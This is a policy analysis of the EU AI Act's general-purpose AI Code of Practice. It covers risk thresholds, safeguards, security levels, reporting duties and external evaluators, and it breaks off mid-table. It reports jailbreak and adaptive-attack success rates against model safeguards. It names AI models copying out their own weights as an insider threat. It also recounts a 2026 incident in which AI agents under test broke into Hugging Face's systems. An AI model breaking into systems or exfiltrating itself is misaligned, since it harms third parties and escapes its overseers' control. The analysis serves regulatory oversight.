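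A fixed baseline would help because the tenth company to release a model would have to consider the risk added by earlier models as well as its own. Google DeepMind's threshold uses such a baseline, measuring a model's harm relative to a world without generative AI. But a fixed baseline doesn't determine how to divide responsibility for the shared risk, and the last company to release a model could fairly complain that it was being held responsible for the others' decisions.

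Marginal-risk clauses also fit awkwardly with the text of the Code, because Measure 4.1 requires the provider to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable. Those risks may be unacceptable even if ten other models already pose them.

At the Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that providers should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German magazine Digital Magazin describes these conditions as strict requirements on evidence and procedure. It adds that a provider would have to document which competing model it relies on and which checks it still carries out, though this may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine also reports that the AI Office has not yet presented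 a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

A statement at a meeting isn't binding, but it carries some weight because Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. Whether remarks at a Taskforce meeting count as guidance is debatable. If the position holds, a provider couldn't cite its competitors to justify lower safeguards at every release, since something that happens every few months isn't exceptional. This would slow the process of providers lowering safeguards in response to one another, but nobody has yet said how far a provider may lower them in a case that does qualify as exceptional.

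### Who should set the limit

In some other fields, public authorities decide how much danger a company may impose on people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the limit for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. The company works out how to stay below that limit.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies shouldn't set risk tolerances alone, because attitudes to risk vary between institutions and countries. It cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. It is easier to agree that third parties should set a threshold than to agree on what it should be. The variation between countries is also a problem for the AI Office, which would need one threshold for 27 member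 states.

Anterola and colleagues give a more practical reason for common minimum thresholds. If one company adopts a weaker or vaguer threshold, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. A shared minimum would relieve that pressure and still let companies set stricter thresholds.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She overstates the problem for acceptance criteria, because a Signatory has to describe and justify its tiers and margins to the AI Office. Her objection is stronger for the smaller choices behind a test score, such as when the testers stopped trying to improve it.

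The best argument for leaving the limit to companies is that a public limit would be very hard to apply. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses damage of more than $1 billion as one criterion for a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues cite an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, far too little to detect given that uncertainty. The comparison is also inexact because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers all cybercrime in a year. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical minimum.

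But companies face the same lack of evidence when they set their own tiers. A public authority could set only the limit on harm, even one as rough as California's, and leave the provider to translate it into a test score. Nobody can calculate that limit for biological risk, but someone still has to decide how much unmeasured danger the public should bear.

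## Choosing safeguards and security levels

A provider that finds a model too risky to release as it stands can add safeguards and assess it again. The Code distinguishes between safety mitigations, which limit the harm people can do with a model they have access to, and security mitigations, which stop people from stealing the model or gaining unauthorized access to it. It gives providers much more freedom over safety mitigations than over security mitigations.

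### A result for safety, a list for security

Commitment 5 has a single measure in the Future of Life Institute edition, Measure 5.1, which requires safety mitigations that are appropriate for how the provider releases the model and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". That pressure includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and fine-tuning attacks, which train the model further to remove its refusals.

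The measure then gives eight examples of safeguards, including removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. None is compulsory, so a provider could use all eight, or only a new method of its own, as long as its safeguards withstand attack.

For security, Appendix 4 sets out 25 objectives and names at least one way of achieving each. Many concern the model's weights, another name for its parameters. For example:

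| Objective | Named measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of the devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent unauthorised access to stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Authorisation of each person and program, with a check at least every six months |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
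| Detect malicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

A provider can replace a named measure, for instance because its infrastructure works differently, but the alternative must achieve the same objective, and the provider has to justify the change to the AI Office. If a company's chips can't protect the weights while the model is running, it could put the model on isolated machines with one narrow connection to the outside, but it would have to explain why no unauthorised person could read the weights there. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule in the payment card industry. A business that struggles to meet a requirement as written may use another method if it can show that the method meets the same security objective.

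The security measures in Appendix 4 are also a minimum. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate security "including" those measures, and under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces minimum requirements. The safeguards listed in Measure 5.1 are only examples.

Some entries in Appendix 4 leave providers more discretion than they appear to, however. Providers must carry out frequent red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which each provider initially judges for itself. They can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

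### Who the provider defends against

The security a provider needs depends on who might attack it, so Measure 6.1 requires each provider to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its measures should protect against. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the provider expects. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

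The Code defines the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure, but no access to the company. This closely follows a category from RAND (2024), the American research organisation's report on securing model weights. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

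| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

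The Code's minimum corresponds to RAND's SL3 only in the attackers it describes. The Code doesn't require the defences that RAND drew up for each level.

State attackers fall under "other expected threat actors", so a provider must include them only if it expects them. The maker of a model that barely enters the systemic-risk class could plausibly say that it expects no state attacks. The maker of a frontier model would find this much harder to argue, since RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. Even a promise to defend against states doesn't specify how large an operation the provider is preparing for. Defending at SL4 means facing ten times as many people with ten times the money as at SL3, and the attackers' budget at SL5 is a hundred times that at SL4. The AI Office should therefore ask which kind of state operation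 the provider means.

There are reasons to set the minimum at SL3. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers can do up to this level than about what states can do. Stronger protection is also very burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply the five levels to research secrets, expect the top two levels to reshape how a company works, with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. They think some of this may be impossible without government help. The technical requirements for the highest level are also new, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision.

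But a company that can't keep out a state may still be building something a state would want to steal. Mitch and colleagues include protection against nation-states in the strictest of the regimes they outline for the United States. The Code could at least have required every provider to say whether its Security Goal covers states and, if not, why. As written, it requires a provider to describe the goal to the AI Office, so the office can notice when the goal leaves out states and ask why.

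The Code's more detailed rules also focus on the weights, but a thief who learned the training methods might not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and encrypting the weights doesn't prevent that.

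### How the form of release changes the safeguards

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet. The provider can filter these requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Staged access also lets the provider control who the users are. The provider can start with a vetted group and widen access if monitoring finds no serious problems, or it can reserve the riskiest capabilities for that group, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Staged access is only as reliable as the vetting, and someone with a stolen password can get around it.

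If anyone can download the weights, the provider loses most of these controls. A user can run the model without its filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The provider also has little chance to correct a mistake, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Before release, the provider can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

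An output filter can be appropriate for a hosted model but nearly worthless for a downloadable one. A provider that plans to publish a model's weights should assess how the model would behave after a competent attacker had retrained it.

A hosted model's safeguards also depend on its security, because a thief gets the weights without the filters. RAND found that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and can then abuse it without restrictions or monitoring. Suppose a model would cause €1 billion of damage a year without filters and €50 million with them. If there is a 10% chance each year that criminals steal the weights and cause the full damage, theft adds €95 million to the expected annual harm. The provider would then do better to spend its next euro on security than on improving the filters.

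### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning appears to be that few people will steal a model if they can get a better one free. RAND makes a similar but narrower point, that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made that model public. The argument is weaker in the Code, where the public model is a different one from the model being exempted.

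A company's model could be worse than a public one at mathematics, coding and most other things, but better at virology because of its training data. The Code doesn't say whether such a model is "inferior". By contrast, its rule on similarly safe models compares both general and risk-specific capabilities and requires a wide enough safety margin. Since the Code aims to reduce systemic risk, the sensible reading is that an "inferior" model must be weaker in every capability relevant to those risks.

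The exemption also covers safeguards against sabotage as well as theft, such as Appendix 4's requirement that providers check training data for signs of tampering. If someone plants hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people use, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't protect those users.

Early in training, a future frontier model is weaker than the best public models, so it seems to be exempt until it overtakes them. An intruder who got into the company's network before then could wait and steal the model once it became more capable. Background checks and secure buildings also take time to introduce, so a provider should have its protections ready well before the exemption ends.

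The exemption is still reasonable because it saves providers from paying to protect a model that a thief has no use for. A model that meets the exemption's condition will also probably keep meeting it, because published weights usually stay available. But Article 55 has no such exemption, so a provider that left a weak but widely used model open to sabotage could still breach the Act. Limiting the exemption to protection against theft would avoid most of this risk.

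### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safety mitigations more thoroughly the more their decision to release a model depends on them. If a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, a light test may be enough. If the provider can justify the release only because a filter blocks requests about weapons, it has to test that filter thoroughly. In these tests, the provider has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

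A filter's success rate can be misleading. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 23%, though the person may open another account. Testing should therefore cover both the filter on its own and how well the whole set of safeguards stops a persistent attacker.

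Evidence from 2025 suggests that determined experts could usually get past deployed safeguards, but the best safeguards had become much harder to beat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Anthropic reported that a new set of filters had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When it invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants still got through every level.

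The result of a safeguard test also depends heavily on whether the tester adapts the attacks to the safeguard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had originally reported success rates near zero. Many of the defences were research prototypes rather than commercial safeguards, but a provider could make the same mistake by testing its filter only against attacks it already knows.

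Almost any safeguard will fail eventually, so "sufficiently robust" has to mean robust against a certain amount of effort. The Code doesn't specify how much. A provider could reasonably accept a filter that takes an expert several days to bypass if its risk scenarios involve only amateurs and it can detect the attempts. It would need much stronger protection if a single successful attempt could reveal the design of a weapon.

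### Which rules are easier to check, and which last longer

An inspector can easily see whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but can only tell whether a filter is robust by attacking it or relying on someone who has. Mitch and colleagues similarly conclude from seven American security regimes that prescriptive rules make enforcement less subjective, while flexible rules need a regulator that can review each company's plan.

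However, someone still has to check that companies comply. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked even multi-factor authentication. Passing a check doesn't guarantee security either. Some of the scanning tools used to enforce the payment card standard missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to conclude which kind of rule produces the best security.

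A required result should stay useful longer than a required technique, since attackers eventually learn to defeat most techniques. But it can still become outdated if regulators don't update their guidance. American rules for chemical plants set 18 outcome-based standards, yet the government didn't revise its cybersecurity guidance for those standards for more than a decade, and some plants found that the guidance no longer applied to them. The same could happen to "sufficiently robust" if the AI Office never explains what it currently expects.

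The security rules are a good compromise between named measures and broader objectives. Inspectors can check the measures, and the objectives will still make sense after the measures become outdated. The minimum Security Goal may age worst, because it defines attackers by their number and budget, and AI tools let ten people do work that used to take many more. The definition says "roughly comparable to" ten professionals, so the AI Office could interpret it as a level of ability that smaller groups can now reach.

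The drafters could have treated some safety mitigations the same way. Detecting repeated attempts to get around a hosted model's filters is a stable objective, and the Code could have named a standard measure for it. Published defences have often failed, so it is harder to name a reliable way of training a model to refuse, and looser wording is defensible there. The AI Office will then have to judge those safeguards mainly by the attacks they have faced, including who the attackers were, how long they had and how often they succeeded.

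## What the provider must record, report and disclose

The AI Office can test a provider's safeguards itself by attacking them, but it will rely on the provider's own documents to learn about most earlier tests and why the provider accepted the remaining risk. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, Commitments 1, 7, 9 and 10 set out what these documents contain and when the provider must share them. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for managing the risk.

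### How a duty to give reasons limits choice

A provider that has to explain a decision in writing still makes the decision, but it can't rely on every reason it might have. Suppose it wants to test a model for only one week because the launch is in eight days. It would be unlikely to give that reason in a report to a regulator, so it has to find a technical reason why one week is enough. If it can't, it has to test for longer or send a report with an obvious gap.

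Written reasons also make it harder for the provider to change its justification later. If the provider writes that a model is safe to release because novices still fail at laboratory work, and a trial then shows that novices succeed with the model's help, the provider can't easily claim that it had relied on a different reason.

EU institutions have a similar duty under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to state the reasons for their legal acts, which lets courts review those acts. A court can see that the reasons contradict the evidence without deciding the technical question again. The AI Office can review a safety margin in much the same way, without first working out which margin it would have chosen.

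However, a company can make a decision for commercial reasons and write the technical justification afterwards. The duty only limits its choice if someone with enough expertise reads the justification and can ask for the evidence behind it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026. The team may have to read long technical reports from every provider with a model in the class.

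| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The AI Office, in full | Within five business days of its confirmation or update |
| Model Report | The AI Office, in full unless national security law requires redactions | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Detailed records | The AI Office | On request |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | The public | Only "if and insofar as necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk |
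| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The Framework

Besides the risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts, the Framework must describe who is responsible for what and how the provider will update the document. It must also name and justify the trigger points at which the provider runs lighter checks on a model during development. Under METR's example Framework, the provider checks a model each time its effective compute doubles, and before giving it new tools or letting new teams use it. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods.

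The Code asks only for a "high-level description" of the provider's processes. METR interprets this as a description of how the provider will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to securing the model. A provider could try writing only a few general sentences on each, but it would struggle to defend the result as a state-of-the-art Framework.

At least once a year, the provider must assess whether its Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must record every instance in which it didn't follow the Framework, with the reasons, and plan a remedy if the same thing could happen again. This record would be very useful to a regulator, but Measure 1.4 obliges the provider to send only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

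### The Model Report

A Framework describes a company's general approach, while a Model Report applies that approach to a particular model. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, how people use it and how the provider intends it to behave, including its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts;
- the provider's reasons for going ahead, and how it made the decision;
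- the results of the risk assessment, including how the provider ran and scored each relevant test;
- the safeguards, with their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- anything new about the model that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training method.

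For each relevant test, the provider must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These help a reader see what a score means in practice, but five samples are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If 5% of a model's answers were alarming, five random samples would have only about a 23% chance of including one, compared with about 95% for 60 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a provider's conclusion depends on the model not behaving in a certain way.

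The provider must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. A report sent on the morning of the launch meets this deadline but leaves the AI Office no time to read it before release. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so the report mostly helps the office find problems afterwards.

The provider can also send the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the provider's reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in the risks, but it need not contain the full test results or a description of the safeguards. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may have the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence.

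The Code treats hosted and downloadable models alike, but the delay is easier to defend for hosted models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies if the full report shows a mistake. The AI Office could use the good-faith condition to refuse the extra time to a provider whose last full report didn't support its interim one.

A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or a better test has appeared. If the provider changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

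A Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without submitting one. The AI Office does get some warning, because the report on an existing model must cover that model's use in developing other models and the provider's plans for the next six months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose the capabilities of the models they use internally, how staff use them, and the safeguards and governance that apply to them. It suggests that developers could include this information in the private reports required under the Code and American state laws.

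### Records for the AI Office

Under Measure 10.1, the provider must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards and, as far as it knows, how the model fits into AI systems. It must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also keep track of its processes, its "key decisions" and its reasons for choosing particular methods, though the ten-year period may not apply to these.

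The provider doesn't have to keep all of this in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves providers from preparing files nobody reads, but it also lets them revise their stated reasons once they know what the regulator is interested in. To guard against this, the AI Office can ask for the original emails, minutes and test logs with their dates, not just a summary written in response to its request.

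### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The provider makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and it can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

On a sensible reading, publication is necessary whenever it could realistically help someone outside the company find or reduce a risk, which would normally be true of a new frontier model. A university biologist may notice that a test omits an important step in making a pathogen, and a company building on the model may need to know which safeguards it can't rely on. A provider could argue that publication is almost never necessary because the AI Office already has the full documents, but it would be overlooking what outsiders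 can contribute, and its reading would leave the measure with very little effect.

Many companies already publish system cards, which describe a model and some of its safety tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, and by some analyses this reporting has worsened over time. Companies also describe their own compliance, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it explained how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such accounts are useful, but readers can't check them against the documents that the AI Office holds.

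### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A provider can arrange them to suit its own structure, but the Code presumes that it has complied if it follows the allocation below, as appropriate for its risks:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages risk. It goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
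- Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It goes to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments. It goes to an executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate. It goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

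The person who launches a product shouldn't also decide whether its safety assessment was good enough. A head of research who wants to release a model is still responsible for the risk, but a colleague checks the assessment and an auditor checks the work of both. The board's committee can then hear about a problem from someone other than the executive who caused it. These people may all work for the company or depend on it, so they can prevent careless decisions more easily than decisions the whole company wants to make.

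The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which contains the four responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification. It recommends priorities for implementing all three measures in the commitment but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. The other two measures require providers to give the responsible people enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture.

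The report relies partly on the principle of effet utile, under which lawyers interpret a rule so that it has a practical effect. On that principle, appointing a chief risk officer without staff or access to test results would hardly count as allocating responsibility. The resources in Measure 8.2 include people, money, information and computation, which an inspector can check more easily than a company's culture. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and the absence of retaliation against whistleblowers. If a company's internal channels fail, its employees can now use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

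### How published frameworks score

No study appears to have scored companies' frameworks against the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft, but doesn't assess whether any company complied.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation SaferAI, goes further by scoring 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

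The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 50%, their overall scores would be 50% and 30%, but the ceiling would be 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it using only commitments that at least one company had already made.

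Governance had the highest top score, at 75%, but a median of only 20%. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. These roles closely resemble the support and assurance responsibilities in Commitment 8, so many companies would have had to create them, or at least write them down, to follow the Code's suggested allocation.

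The Future of Life Institute published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares the grades for safety frameworks, one of the index's six areas, with SaferAI's scores for the five companies in both studies.

| Company | SaferAI overall score | SaferAI governance score | Index grade for frameworks |
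|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

The rankings are similar, partly because both studies divide frameworks into the same four areas. But 34% looks like a clear fail, while B- looks like a respectable pass. SaferAI measured companies against a benchmark it calls aspirational, whereas the index's reviewers gave each company a single grade for the whole area and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. Neither result shows whether a company complies with the law.

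The studies also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version, before the company dropped its promise to pause, while the index's evidence includes the newer one. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning such pledges. The index also found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

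A company may do less than its framework promises or more than it publishes. For example, SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI didn't test whether the promised processes were any good. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the company that ranked third.

The index gave Mistral an F for its framework and recommended that it publish a full one. Mistral has signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it must have given the AI Office a Framework, even if the public can't see it. SaferAI left out the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because it considered the company's main policy more comprehensive. Only the AI Office can compare the documents that Signatories rely on to demonstrate compliance.

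### Monitoring a model after release

A Model Report contains predictions about how people will use a model. Measure 3.5 requires the provider to check these predictions through post-market monitoring, which lasts from the model's release until the provider withdraws it. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, and use it to decide whether the risks are still acceptable and the report is still accurate.

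The provider chooses how to monitor the model. The Code's examples include feedback from users, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage data. If the provider runs its own chatbot on the model, it has to monitor the model there too. The provider must also give independent external evaluators free access to the model unless an exception applies.

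Providers can learn things from usage data that they would not have learned from any test. Suppose a provider assumed that almost nobody would let its model operate industrial equipment, but a year later 300 factories were doing so. An assumption behind its risk estimate would then be wrong, even if the model's capabilities had not changed.

If anyone can download a model, its provider sees much less of how people use it. The provider can search software repositories and ask for reports, but it has no logs from copies running on other people's machines. Its first assessment therefore has to be more cautious about how people might use the model.

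### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and it applies throughout the model's life, not just after release. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
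| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have longer to report a death than an infrastructure failure, such as a power cut, or a theft of model weights. This is probably because the damage from a failure or theft can keep spreading, and the authorities may still be able to limit it if they hear quickly.

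The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with an analysis of the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so a provider has less reason to wait for its lawyers to establish who was at fault.

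### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models at the time. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage make it possible to compare the events with the Code's deadlines:

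- 11 to 13 July: the attack takes place.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- 25 July: the five-day deadline expires, if it started on 20 July.
- 2 August: the Commission's power to fine providers begins.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood, publish theirs.

OpenAI had signed the Code, so on these dates it would have had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline would have been earlier if OpenAI's staff knew before 20 July that its models were involved. For instance, if they knew on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the report would have been due on 21 July. An investigator would therefore want to know when an employee first made the connection, as well as when the company reached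 its conclusion.

It is less clear that the attack was a "serious incident" under the AI Act. Article 3(49) defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list doesn't include cyberattacks, but an intrusion could still qualify because of its results, for example if it exposed personal data in breach of EU law or seriously damaged the victim's systems.

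The Code lists cyberattacks in its five-day category, but its glossary states that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A provider could therefore argue that a cyberattack without one of the four results isn't a serious incident, so no deadline applies. The better reading is that a Signatory should report it. The drafters would have had little reason to write a separate category for cybersecurity breaches if it only repeated the other three, and Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

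A provider could also argue that it was only testing the models, since Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. This defence would be weak if either of the two models was already on the market. It is stronger for an unreleased model, but Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development, and the Code's reporting duty applies to the "entire model lifecycle". That lifecycle begins with the large training run, well before release, according to Commission guidelines quoted by METR. It would also be strange to treat an attack on another company's servers as a private research matter. A Signatory should therefore report such an attack even if its model is unreleased, though a court might not agree that failing to do so breached the Act itself.

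Even if the attack wasn't a serious incident, it was arguably a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code lists a near miss as one example of grounds for updating a Model Report. OpenAI would have had to consider whether its justification for any released model still held. Other Signatories with similar models would have had to do the same, because the example also covers similar models.

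Soares reported on 30 July that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence". By then OpenAI had publicly described the attack as an unprecedented security incident. Silence doesn't show that the AI Office was uninformed, because providers send incident reports confidentially. But if the AI Office first learned of OpenAI's role from the company's public statement, the reporting duty had failed, since it is meant to inform the regulator early enough to act. Public accounts don't appear to establish whether OpenAI had already sent a report. The AI Office could settle this without revealing anything sensitive by confirming whether and when it received one.

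## Independent evaluators and when a provider may do without them

Most of the content of a Model Report comes from the provider. The main exception is the work of outside testers. A Signatory must appoint them before it releases a model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The duty and both exemptions are in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition.

### Who counts as independent

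An independent external evaluator is a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, and the contract and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

A provider can still pay an evaluator, as long as the evaluator doesn't depend on the provider. The Code doesn't set a threshold for dependence. A laboratory that gets 5% of its income from one developer can afford to lose the contract, but one that gets 60% probably can't.

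An evaluator can also depend on a developer without being paid. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On a very strict reading, this could be operational dependence, but that reading would exclude nearly every evaluator, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation.

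To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. Those who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to protect them. The provider's duty to give evaluators access doesn't override its duty to run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights.

### What evaluators get before release

The provider must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, just as it must for its own testers. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations. The Code's period of at least 20 business days also applies to them, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' requests or the model's answers without their express permission. Otherwise it could learn which weaknesses they look for and prepare its next model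 for the same questions.

"Adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot open here. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access and match each to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate":

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard | When it might suit |
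|---|---|---|---|---|
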